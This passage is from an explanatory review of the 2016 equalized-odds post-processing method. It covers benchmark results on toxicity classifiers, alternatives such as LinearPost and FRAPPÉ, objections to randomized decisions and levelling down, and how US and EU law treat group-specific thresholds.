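| Test texts that mention race | 1,911 | 685 |
| Test texts that mention gender | 4,367 | 375 |

The text classification experiments used AIF360's version of the correction, which works on yes/no labels. They measured balanced accuracy because labeling every Jigsaw comment harmless is already about 92% accurate. AIF360's correction also optimizes balanced accuracy, so this test avoids the mismatch between objective and metric that affected some of the tabular comparisons.

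On Jigsaw, the correction greatly reduced the equalized-odds gap and lowered balanced accuracy somewhat. On HateXplain, it reduced the gap substantially for every model shown, but balanced accuracy fell considerably, in some cases by more than six percentage points. The text gives no other figure for the 2016 method, whose remaining results appear only as points on charts. The Jigsaw points come from the development split, not the test split. Baldini and colleagues don't say whether they divided the development data for the 2016 method, as they did for the Fair Score Transformer. If they fitted and measured the correction on the same comments, the gap would be close to zero by construction.

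Baldini and colleagues also don't explain why the correction reduced performance so much more on HateXplain. One possible reason is that it used predicted labels rather than scores. Suppose a classifier flags posts that mention religion too readily and operates at (0.4, 0.9) for them and at (0.2, 0.7) for other posts. Balanced accuracy is 0.75 in both groups. As in case B, neither group can move to the other's operating point, and the best shared point is (1/3, 0.75), where balanced accuracy is 0.708. The correction reaches it by randomly cancelling one in six flags on posts that mention religion and randomly flagging one in six of the previously unflagged posts that don't. With scores, separate thresholds might match the groups without randomization. Baldini and colleagues did not test a score-based version of the 2016 method.

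*Analyzing Fairness of Computer Vision and Natural Language Processing Models* (2024) comes closest to a second direct test. It applies Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, alone and in sequence with other methods, to a text classifier with an accuracy of 0.981, and measures the demographic-parity and equalized-odds differences. ThresholdOptimizer does not enforce equalized odds by default, so the comparison tests the 2016 method only if the researchers selected that constraint.

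### How much the gap varies by chance

Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of training examples, so Baldini and colleagues trained each model with 11 random seeds. On Jigsaw, changing only the seed moved the equalized-odds gap by up to 0.05. On HateXplain, with religion as the attribute, the gap varied by 0.15 or more for several models. For DeBERTa-large, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.30 while balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80.

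This variation between seeds matters when someone compares methods that start from separately trained models, or wants to predict the gap after retraining. A difference of 0.05 between two methods on HateXplain means little if each result comes from one seed. The variation doesn't add noise to a comparison of one trained model before and after correction.

Given this spread, a developer could instead train DeBERTa-large 11 times on HateXplain, where a run takes between ten minutes and an hour, and keep the version with the smallest gap. This would sacrifice almost no balanced accuracy. Some of that version's advantage would be luck, because the test set has only 468 posts that mention religion. If half of them are toxic and the classifier catches 80% of toxic posts in each group, the 95% interval for the TPR difference is about ±0.06. The developer would therefore have to confirm the smaller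 gap on new posts.

Collecting more training data can also reduce the gap. On Jigsaw, the gap generally kept shrinking as the training set grew, even after accuracy had levelled off, but on HateXplain it went up and down without a clear trend.

### Other methods in the same study

Baldini and colleagues plot the 2016 method as a single point beside two curves. One curve comes from the Fair Score Transformer, and the other from adjusting a single threshold for all comments with no fairness step.

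The study's best-known result came from the Fair Score Transformer. For BERT, a widely used model with 110 million parameters, it reduced the gap on Jigsaw from 0.18 to 0.08 for religion and from 0.10 to 0.05 for gender, but only from 0.10 to 0.09 for race. The study's headline result, halving the gap with a 2% loss of accuracy, didn't come from the 2016 method either.

Baldini and colleagues fitted the Fair Score Transformer on the broad groups and then checked narrower ones. The gap fell from 0.20 to 0.11 for comments that mention Muslims and from 0.10 to 0.03 for those that mention Christians. It stayed at 0.06 for comments about Jewish people and at 0.15 for comments about LGBT people. They did not publish the same check for the 2016 method.

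Adjusting a single threshold gave some useful trade-offs on Jigsaw but did not help on HateXplain. The groups' error rates converge at extreme thresholds, so a small gap between them may mean only that the classifier has stopped catching toxic comments.

### Scores near 0 and 1

Fine-tuned language models tend to give scores very close to 0 or 1. This doesn't affect a correction that uses only labels. It needn't hurt one that uses scores, because the ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores. For example, a threshold of 0.997 separates a comment scored 0.999 from comments scored 0.990 and 0.995, but a search limited to thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 would treat all three alike. Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer avoids this problem because, according to Defrance and colleagues, it generates every possible threshold.

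Scores near 0 and 1 matter more for methods that use them as probabilities. Baldini and colleagues used logistic regression to recalibrate the scores for the Fair Score Transformer, but this made little difference to the trade-offs.

Using a separate threshold for each identity had poor results in a recent test. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 160,000 Civil Comments. For each identity, Surana chose the threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 that brought the overall error rate closest to the rate for comments that mention no identity. The difference in error rates fell only from 0.199 to 0.197 for comments that mention white people. For comments that mention Muslims, it grew from 0.093 to 0.112, or about five more errors among 247 comments.

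The model whose thresholds Surana adjusted is much worse at separating toxic from harmless comments when they mention white people. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one, was 0.763 for these comments and 0.940 overall. Separate thresholds can't make up for that difference. This weakness is a likelier cause than the one Surana gives, which is harmless comments with extreme scores that no threshold can separate from toxic ones. Only 0.5% of the harmless comments that mention white people scored above 0.9.

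The 2016 method would close the TPR and FPR gaps here, but mainly by adding random errors to predictions for other groups. The error rates on the 276 test comments that mention white people could determine the error rates on the 18,217 that mention no identity.

### LinearPost: correcting without a recorded group

The 2016 method needs a group label for each comment, but a moderation system has the text without that label. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) introduced LinearPost, which uses estimated probabilities of group membership instead.

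For equalized odds with two groups, LinearPost needs four probabilities for each comment, which add up to 1: toxic and mentions religion, toxic and doesn't, harmless and mentions religion, and harmless and doesn't. Without a fairness constraint, the most accurate rule flags a comment if the two "toxic" probabilities add up to more than the two "harmless" ones. LinearPost gives each probability its own weight before comparing the two sums.

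Suppose a classifier wrongly flags too many harmless comments that mention religion. LinearPost might then raise the weight on "harmless and mentions religion" from 1 to 1.5 and lower the weight on "harmless and doesn't" to 0.5, leaving the "toxic" weights at 1. Let s be the probability that a comment is toxic and q the probability that it mentions religion, and suppose that the two are independent once the text is known. The rule flags the comment if

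s > (1 − s)·(1.5q + 0.5(1 − q)), which is the same as s > (0.5 + q)/(1.5 + q)

| Probability that the comment mentions religion | Flag if the probability of toxicity is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 |

The threshold therefore rises smoothly with the chance that the comment mentions religion.

LinearPost finds the weights by solving a linear program on a sample of comments. The program minimizes expected errors while keeping the gap within a chosen tolerance, and the weights come from how much each fairness limit reduces accuracy. This step uses predicted probabilities in place of true outcomes and groups. The method also adds a very small random number to each score to break ties. If the group is known and one group's ROC curve lies above the other's, the solution magnifies this noise for the group with the higher curve, which has the same effect as the lottery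 in the 2016 method.

The program can therefore find a gap of zero when the real gap is larger. Xian and Zhao prove that the real gap exceeds the tolerance by no more than a measure of the group predictor's calibration error. They also show that an inaccurate group predictor can cause a larger loss of accuracy as the tolerance gets smaller. On real data, calibrating the predictions often improved fairness or accuracy, but not always.

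Xian and Zhao's text experiment used BERT to predict which of 28 occupations a person has from BiasBios, a set of 393,423 short biographies, with sex as the protected attribute. Full equalized odds compares men and women on every pair of true and predicted occupations, 784 in all. In most of their tests, LinearPost had the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness among the post-processing methods, especially with many classes. Methods that act during training were sometimes more accurate but usually could not make the gap between groups as small. Xian and Zhao report the BiasBios results only as curves and did not include the 2016 method in the comparison.

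### Large language models as classifiers

Developers can now classify toxic comments without fine-tuning a model, by asking a large language model whether each comment is toxic. Atwood and colleagues tried this with PaLM 2. Asking the model to be fair had little effect, and the false positive rate (FPR) for comments that mention Muslims or Jewish people remained about 40% above the rate for comments that mention Christians. They also tested FRAPPÉ, a post-processing method that trains a small second model and adds its output to the original score. FRAPPÉ reduced the differences in FPR without a severe loss of performance. When they instead trained a classifier on PaLM 2's internal representation of each comment, building fairness into the training generally worked better than FRAPPÉ.

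The researchers left out the 2016 method because they considered it infeasible to obtain the group for each new case. This objection is stronger when the group describes a person than when it describes a text. For example, a second classifier can estimate whether a comment mentions religion, and the correction could use that estimate, subject to the risks of wrong group labels.

Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, did use a language model to estimate the group. They tested GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 on Civil Comments, BiasBios and three tabular datasets, with each row of a table written out as text. Their procedure has three steps:

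1. Ask the model multiple-choice questions about the outcome and the group. For Civil Comments, one question asks whether the comment is toxic and five ask whether it mentions a particular religion.
2. Read the probability that the model gives to each answer, and recalibrate these probabilities on labelled examples.
3. Use them as inputs to LinearPost or to one of two methods that build fairness into training.

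Post-processing requires no access to the model's weights, so it works with commercial models that return only answers and their probabilities. The corrected classifiers generally had better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than a mixture of the uncorrected classifier and a constant one. Xian and colleagues show accuracy and gaps only as curves, but they list the gap of the most accurate classifier for each task, which indicates how much there was to correct.

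| Dataset | Groups | Measure | Gap of the most accurate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Sex | Equalized odds | 0.083 |
| COMPAS | Two racial groups | Equalized odds | 0.218 |
| ACSIncome | Five racial groups | Equalized odds | 0.315 |
| BiasBios | Sex | Equalized odds | 0.490 |
| Civil Comments | Religions mentioned | Weighted FPR difference | 0.007 |

The BiasBios gap is the largest difference among the 784 pairs of true and predicted occupations, so a large difference in one occupation is enough to make the gap large. To save computing time, Xian and colleagues used LinearPost to equalize only the 28 true positive rates on this dataset.

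The Civil Comments figure looks small because its calculation multiplies each group's difference from the average false positive rate by the share of all comments that are harmless and belong to that group. If these shares add up to 0.1 and the typical difference is 0.07, the result is 0.007. The figure therefore can't be compared with the gap of 0.18 that Baldini and colleagues found for religion.

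Asking about the group usually improved the results, but it did not help on either text dataset. On BiasBios, the model's probabilities for the 28 occupations already revealed a person's sex with a balanced accuracy of 0.88. Adding the question about sex raised that accuracy to nearly 1.

LinearPost with estimated groups and FRAPPÉ both use information in the text that the original yes/no output leaves out, so their results don't show how well the 2016 method would work on the same models.

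### Tests with other measures

Some studies reduce unfairness in text classifiers through training. Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, trained models to give the same answer when some words in a comment are replaced with similar ones. On Jigsaw, one such method cut their equalized-odds measure from 0.508 to 0.184, while the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.957 to 0.913. Their measure adds up differences across many identity groups, so it differs from the equalized-odds gap used here. The measure would also be zero for a model that flagged nothing, and the area under the curve wouldn't show this because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

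*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) compares 56 large language models on 2,000 comments from the Civil Comments dataset, half of which mention Black people and half white people. It measures demographic parity, so it doesn't show whether the models make more mistakes on comments about one group than the other.

In *When to Invoke*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) change the group named in a sentence and check whether the model's toxicity score changes. If the scores vary too much, they prompt the model to reassess all the versions together. In their example, scores of 0.88, 0.69 and 0.82 become 0.72, 0.71 and 0.73. But the second prompt includes an instruction to keep the scores within 0.02 of one another, so the smaller spread mainly shows that the model followed it. Equal scores for reworded versions of a sentence also don't guarantee equal error rates on real comments,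 where the groups appear in different kinds of sentences.

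## Whether to deploy it: random decisions, levelling down and the law

Benchmarks measure accuracy and the gap between groups. Anyone who deploys the correction also has to justify it to the people it turns down, including some the original model would have approved.

### Decisions by lottery

The strict correction usually decides some cases at random. Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, object that this discards information the lender already has. The added errors also fall on people at random rather than on those about whom the model is least certain. Neither group has a reason to prefer the result. In case A, group 1's decisions stay the same and group 0's get worse.

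The complaint about luck depends partly on which lottery the lender uses. In the earlier example with high, middle and low scores, a careful choice of lottery spared every high scorer in group 0 from random rejection. But the lender still approved about a fifth of the 80 low scorers by lot, although 70 of the 80 were truly negative.

Noriega-Campero and colleagues would instead collect more information where the model is unsure. The decision maker adds one feature at a time for each applicant until the estimated chance of a positive outcome rises above an upper limit or falls below a lower one, or until no features are left. A simpler version uses a fixed number of features for each group, with more for the group that is harder to classify. On a survey of 70,305 Mexican households, where the task was to identify the poor ones, this simpler version equalized both error rates without a lottery.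 When the number of features was limited, both versions could make far fewer errors than randomization. However, a lender that already holds every feature for every applicant could equalize the rates this way only by ignoring some features of the group that is easier to classify, which also wastes information.

Random decisions make near-exact equality possible. Tang and Zhang compared two fairness methods on 500 simulated cases, one with random decisions and one without. The methods' accuracy was about the same (0.54 and 0.55), but the gap between groups was 0.03 with randomness and 0.34 without. Both methods were much less accurate than the uncorrected model (0.71) and only slightly more accurate than a coin toss (0.50).

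Tang and Zhang also describe how an applicant could defeat the lottery. Someone whose score falls between the two thresholds can keep asking the bank to rerun the model until it approves them. If everyone did this, only the lower threshold would matter, and the error rates would generally differ between groups again. The rule that sometimes ignores the score is even easier to defeat, because it gives everyone some chance of approval. A low scorer in group 0 with a 17.5% chance of approval would have an 85% chance of at least one approval in ten tries.

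A lender can prevent this by making one random draw for each applicant and keeping the result on file until the applicant's circumstances change. But the lender can't stop applicants from trying another lender that uses the same method with its own draws.

### Similar people, different odds

The lottery can also give people with similar scores very different chances of a loan. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, by Small, Sokol and colleagues, shows this on a rescaled version of the credit scores from the 2016 paper. A white applicant with a score of 25 has a 50% chance of a loan, while one with a score of 24.5 has none, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 49.5 also has a 50% chance, although the applicant with 25 is 6.6 times as likely to default.

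The possible odds also differ between groups. Only white applicants can have a 50% chance of approval, and only Black applicants can have a 97.2% chance. Small and colleagues propose a criterion called equalised individual odds, which requires any chance of approval that exists in one group to exist, at some score, in every other group.

Their remedy replaces the flat probability between the thresholds with a curve that rises from 0 at the lower threshold to 1 at the upper one. If the thresholds are 40 and 60 and the flat probability is 0.5, the simplest curve is a straight line, which gives an applicant who scores 45 a 25% chance and one who scores 55 a 75% chance. The average over the interval is still 0.5, but repayers tend to have higher scores than defaulters, so the change shifts the TPR and FPR, and the lender has to fit the thresholds again.

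On the credit data, the smooth curves changed accuracy by less than 0.02 percentage points for white, Black and Asian applicants, and the gap stayed close to zero. This is expected, because rules at the same operating point are equally accurate. Depending on the curve, the white applicant with a score of 49.5 became 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one with a score of 25.

The smooth curves don't help Hispanic applicants. Their ROC curve is the lowest at the shared operating point, so they have a single threshold, at a score of 30. Their chance of a loan jumps from 0 to 100% there, which is a bigger jump than the lottery produces. No Hispanic applicant can have a chance in between, so the solution fails the new criterion if the criterion covers all four groups. The smooth curves also keep the lottery and the incentive to reapply.

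A lender with a fine-grained score can avoid random decisions by requiring only equal opportunity or by allowing a large enough difference in error rates between groups, though any threshold will still separate people with nearly identical scores. Neither option reliably avoids random decisions when the predictor gives only yes/no outputs.

### Who pays for levelling down

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that levelling down is seldom justified. Their example is a model that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. A hospital can first reclassify some Black patients from low to high risk, starting with those about whom the model is least certain. This catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. Once further changes of this kind would reduce accuracy too much, the hospital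 can still narrow the gap by reclassifying some white patients from high to low risk, but this misses more cancers and helps no Black patient.

Methods that maximize accuracy under an equality constraint tend to take both steps, because changing uncertain cases in both groups reduces accuracy less than making all the changes in one group. Mittelstadt and colleagues call the result "strict egalitarianism by default". A strict egalitarian values equality for its own sake, even when it makes nobody better off. Few philosophers hold this view, and most people who design fairness methods have not chosen it deliberately.

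They accept that levelling down can sometimes be justified. When a resource is scarce, one group may have to lose some of it for another to gain, as when a college moves sports funding from men's teams to women's. Levelling down can also be a protest. Benton County, Oregon, suspended all marriage licences until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry. But catching one patient's cancer doesn't normally require missing another's. This objection to levelling down is weaker if a hospital has a fixed number of follow-up scans, because flagging fewer patients in one group frees scans for the other.

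Their alternative is a minimum rate for every group, for example a TPR of at least 0.8. No group's rate has to fall to meet it. The table shows this minimum applied to case A, with 100 truly positive and 100 truly negative people in each group.

| Rule | Missed positives, group 0 | Missed positives, group 1 | False positives, group 0 | False positives, group 1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
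| No correction | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 0.80 |
| Equalized odds | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0.70 |
| Equal opportunity | 30 | 30 | 8 | 30 | 0.76 |
| TPR of at least 0.8 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 53 | 0.77 |
| TPR of at least 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 77 | 0.73 |

If the model screens for cancer, it misses 20 cases with a minimum TPR of 0.9, compared with 60 under either equality rule. It also sends 77 of the 100 healthy people in group 1 for unnecessary checks. A minimum TPR doesn't limit false positives, and flagging everyone would satisfy it. The hospital could add a maximum FPR, but group 1's model can't reach a TPR of 0.8 with an FPR of 0.3, so it couldn't meet both of those limits. Minimum rates make the trade-off explicit, but the hospital still needs a better model or more money for follow-up checks.

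Mittelstadt and colleagues tested minimum rates on the Adult income data by adjusting each group's threshold separately. As they raised the minimum share of positive predictions, women's share rose until it matched men's, and then both rose together. For a given gap, this approach was usually less accurate than an equality constraint. They plotted these results only for the training data, so the plots don't show how well the minimums hold for new people.

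Hardt and colleagues see a company's losses under a fairness constraint as a useful incentive. Without a constraint, the company may not find it worthwhile to learn how to classify a small group, and its poor predictions then harm qualified people in that group. Under equal opportunity or equalized odds, the company bears the loss from those predictions and can respond by collecting better data. The incentive is stronger under equalized odds because the loss doesn't shrink with the size of the group.

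This argument fits lending fairly well. In the opening example, moving blue applicants to the orange group's rates makes the lender turn down 12 more repayers and accept 4 more defaulters for every 100 blue applicants. The lender loses money on all 16, but the change also harms the 12 repayers, who lose their loans.

In medical screening, patients bear most of the harm. If case A describes a cancer test, the corrected test misses 20 more cancers for every 100 people in group 0 who have the disease. The hospital pays for extra checks on healthy people and perhaps for later treatment. Its incentive to improve the model depends on who pays for late treatment and whether patients can sue. Even if that incentive works, patients are worse off until the model improves.

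Content moderation probably fits the argument less well than lending. Removing a harmless comment hurts its writer, and leaving up an abusive one hurts its targets. The platform pays for appeals and human reviewers, and may lose users or advertisers, but a single mistake costs it almost nothing. The people affected also may not belong to the group in question, since the group is usually based on what a comment mentions, not on who wrote it.

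The incentive also disappears if the company can drop the correction. A lender that adopted equalized odds voluntarily would spend less by abandoning it than by building a better model. The argument is therefore strongest when a regulator or a contract imposes the requirement, and the company loses money on its own mistakes and can improve the model. Mittelstadt and colleagues allow for a similar tactic as a temporary measure, in which developers make a model worse for the better-served group so that nobody deploys it until it works for everyone.

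### When unequal error rates are not clearly unfair

All of this assumes that the original gap was a problem. Error rates alone can't establish that, and the 2016 paper shows why with two invented cases, one involving a proxy for the group and the other a relevant feature.

Call the groups +1 and −1, make them equal in size, and let Y be 1 for people who would repay and −1 for those who would default. In the proxy case, 88% of group +1 would repay, compared with 12% of group −1. The lender sees two features. X₁ might be the language an applicant speaks at home, and it reveals only the group, so X₁ = A. X₂ is a noisy measure of the applicant's own reliability, equal to Y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate score is

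R* = X₁ + X₂

This score adds a point for belonging to one group and subtracts a point for belonging to the other. The best score that satisfies equalized odds is X₂ alone.

In the relevant-feature case, the lender sees one feature, X₃, such as income, which differs between the groups. The chance of repayment depends only on X₃ and is the same function of it in both groups:

P(Y = 1 | X₃) = 1/(1 + e^(−2X₃))

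The most accurate score is now X₃ itself, and the best equalized-odds score is X₃ − A. Hardt and colleagues choose the distribution of X₃ so that group, outcome, best score and corrected score have exactly the same joint distribution as in the proxy case. With equal costs for the two kinds of mistake, both cases therefore give these results:

| | Group +1 (FPR, TPR) | Group −1 (FPR, TPR) | Accuracy |
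|---|---|---|---|
| Approve if the best score is above 0 | (0.50, 0.98) | (0.02, 0.50) | 0.92 |
| Approve if the corrected score is above 0 | (0.16, 0.84) | (0.16, 0.84) | 0.84 |

An applicant from group +1 with a best score of 0.5 has a 73% chance of repaying, and an applicant from group −1 with a best score of −0.5 has a 27% chance. The correction changes the first applicant's score to −0.5 and the second's to 0.5, so the first is refused and the second is approved.

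In the proxy case, that seems defensible. The first applicant has a poor record, and the model favoured them only because most people in their group repay. The second has a good record, and the model rated them lower because of their group. In the relevant-feature case, the first applicant has the higher income, but the lender refuses them because of their group.

To tell which case applies, a lender has to find out what the features measure and why repayment rates differ between the groups. More data on error rates would not settle the question. Even a lender that could see all three features would find only that X₃ = X₁ + X₂, which fits both explanations.

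Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that in the relevant-feature case their method amounts to a kind of affirmative action. They defend it by arguing that an imperfect score tends to correlate more strongly with the group than the outcome does. In this example, the correlation with the group is 0.83 for the best score and 0.76 for repayment. The correction moves the burden of uncertainty from the disadvantaged group to the lender. Someone who thinks income is a fair basis for lending, however it is distributed, can accept these figures and still reject the correction.

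### What the law allows

The correction uses group membership to make each decision, and US employment law forbids a close equivalent. Section 2000e-2(l) of title 42, as printed in the U.S. Code (2011), applies to tests used to select or refer people for jobs or promotions. It forbids adjusting the scores, using different cutoff scores or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

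An employer that set different pass marks for men and women would therefore break this rule, even if it aimed to equalize error rates. Randomly reversing some results in one group would also alter them on a forbidden basis. The ban also covers separate thresholds used to reach minimum rates. It is unclear from the wording whether a model that ranks CVs counts as an employment-related test. Even if it doesn't, the next subsection generally makes an employment practice unlawful when one of the same five characteristics was a motivating factor.

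US law is more tolerant of levelling down itself. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools instead of desegregating them, and the Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. The main legal risk of the correction in the United States is therefore its use of group membership rather than the harm it does to the better-served group.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics. A separate threshold for each race treats applicants differently because of their race, so a lender would need a specific legal basis for it. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) changed Regulation B, which implements the act. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the new rule took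 effect on July 21, 2026, and removes liability for disparate impact, which arises when a neutral policy harms one group more than another without intent to discriminate. The law firm adds that courts may not agree with the bureau's reading of the act.

The rule also restricts special purpose credit programs, which extend credit to people who have historically had poor access to it and offer a possible legal basis for considering an applicant's group. For-profit lenders may no longer use certain protected characteristics to define who qualifies, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains. The National Consumer Law Center says in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that this practically eliminates such programs at for-profit lenders. US lenders now have less legal pressure to close a gap in error rates and less legal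 freedom to use group-specific thresholds to close it.

European Union law also addresses whether a company may process the group data at all. Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally allowed the processing of sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act, and the permission now appears in a new Article 4a. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

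artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data only exceptionally, and only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the main conditions. Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, must be insufficient for the purpose. The provider must restrict reuse, keep the data secure and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The amendment also extends the permission to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models.

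The permission covers "special categories" of data, which in EU law include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. A company can rely on it to measure error rates by ethnic group and fit a correction. It doesn't cover applying a different threshold to each ethnic group, which is a question for EU and national discrimination law.

The deletion condition also does not fit the 2016 method well. A derived predictor needs the group of every new applicant, while the condition seems to be written for a correction that is eventually finished. A company could delete each applicant's group after the decision, but it would still have to collect the next applicant's. A method that uses the group only during training fits the condition more easily.
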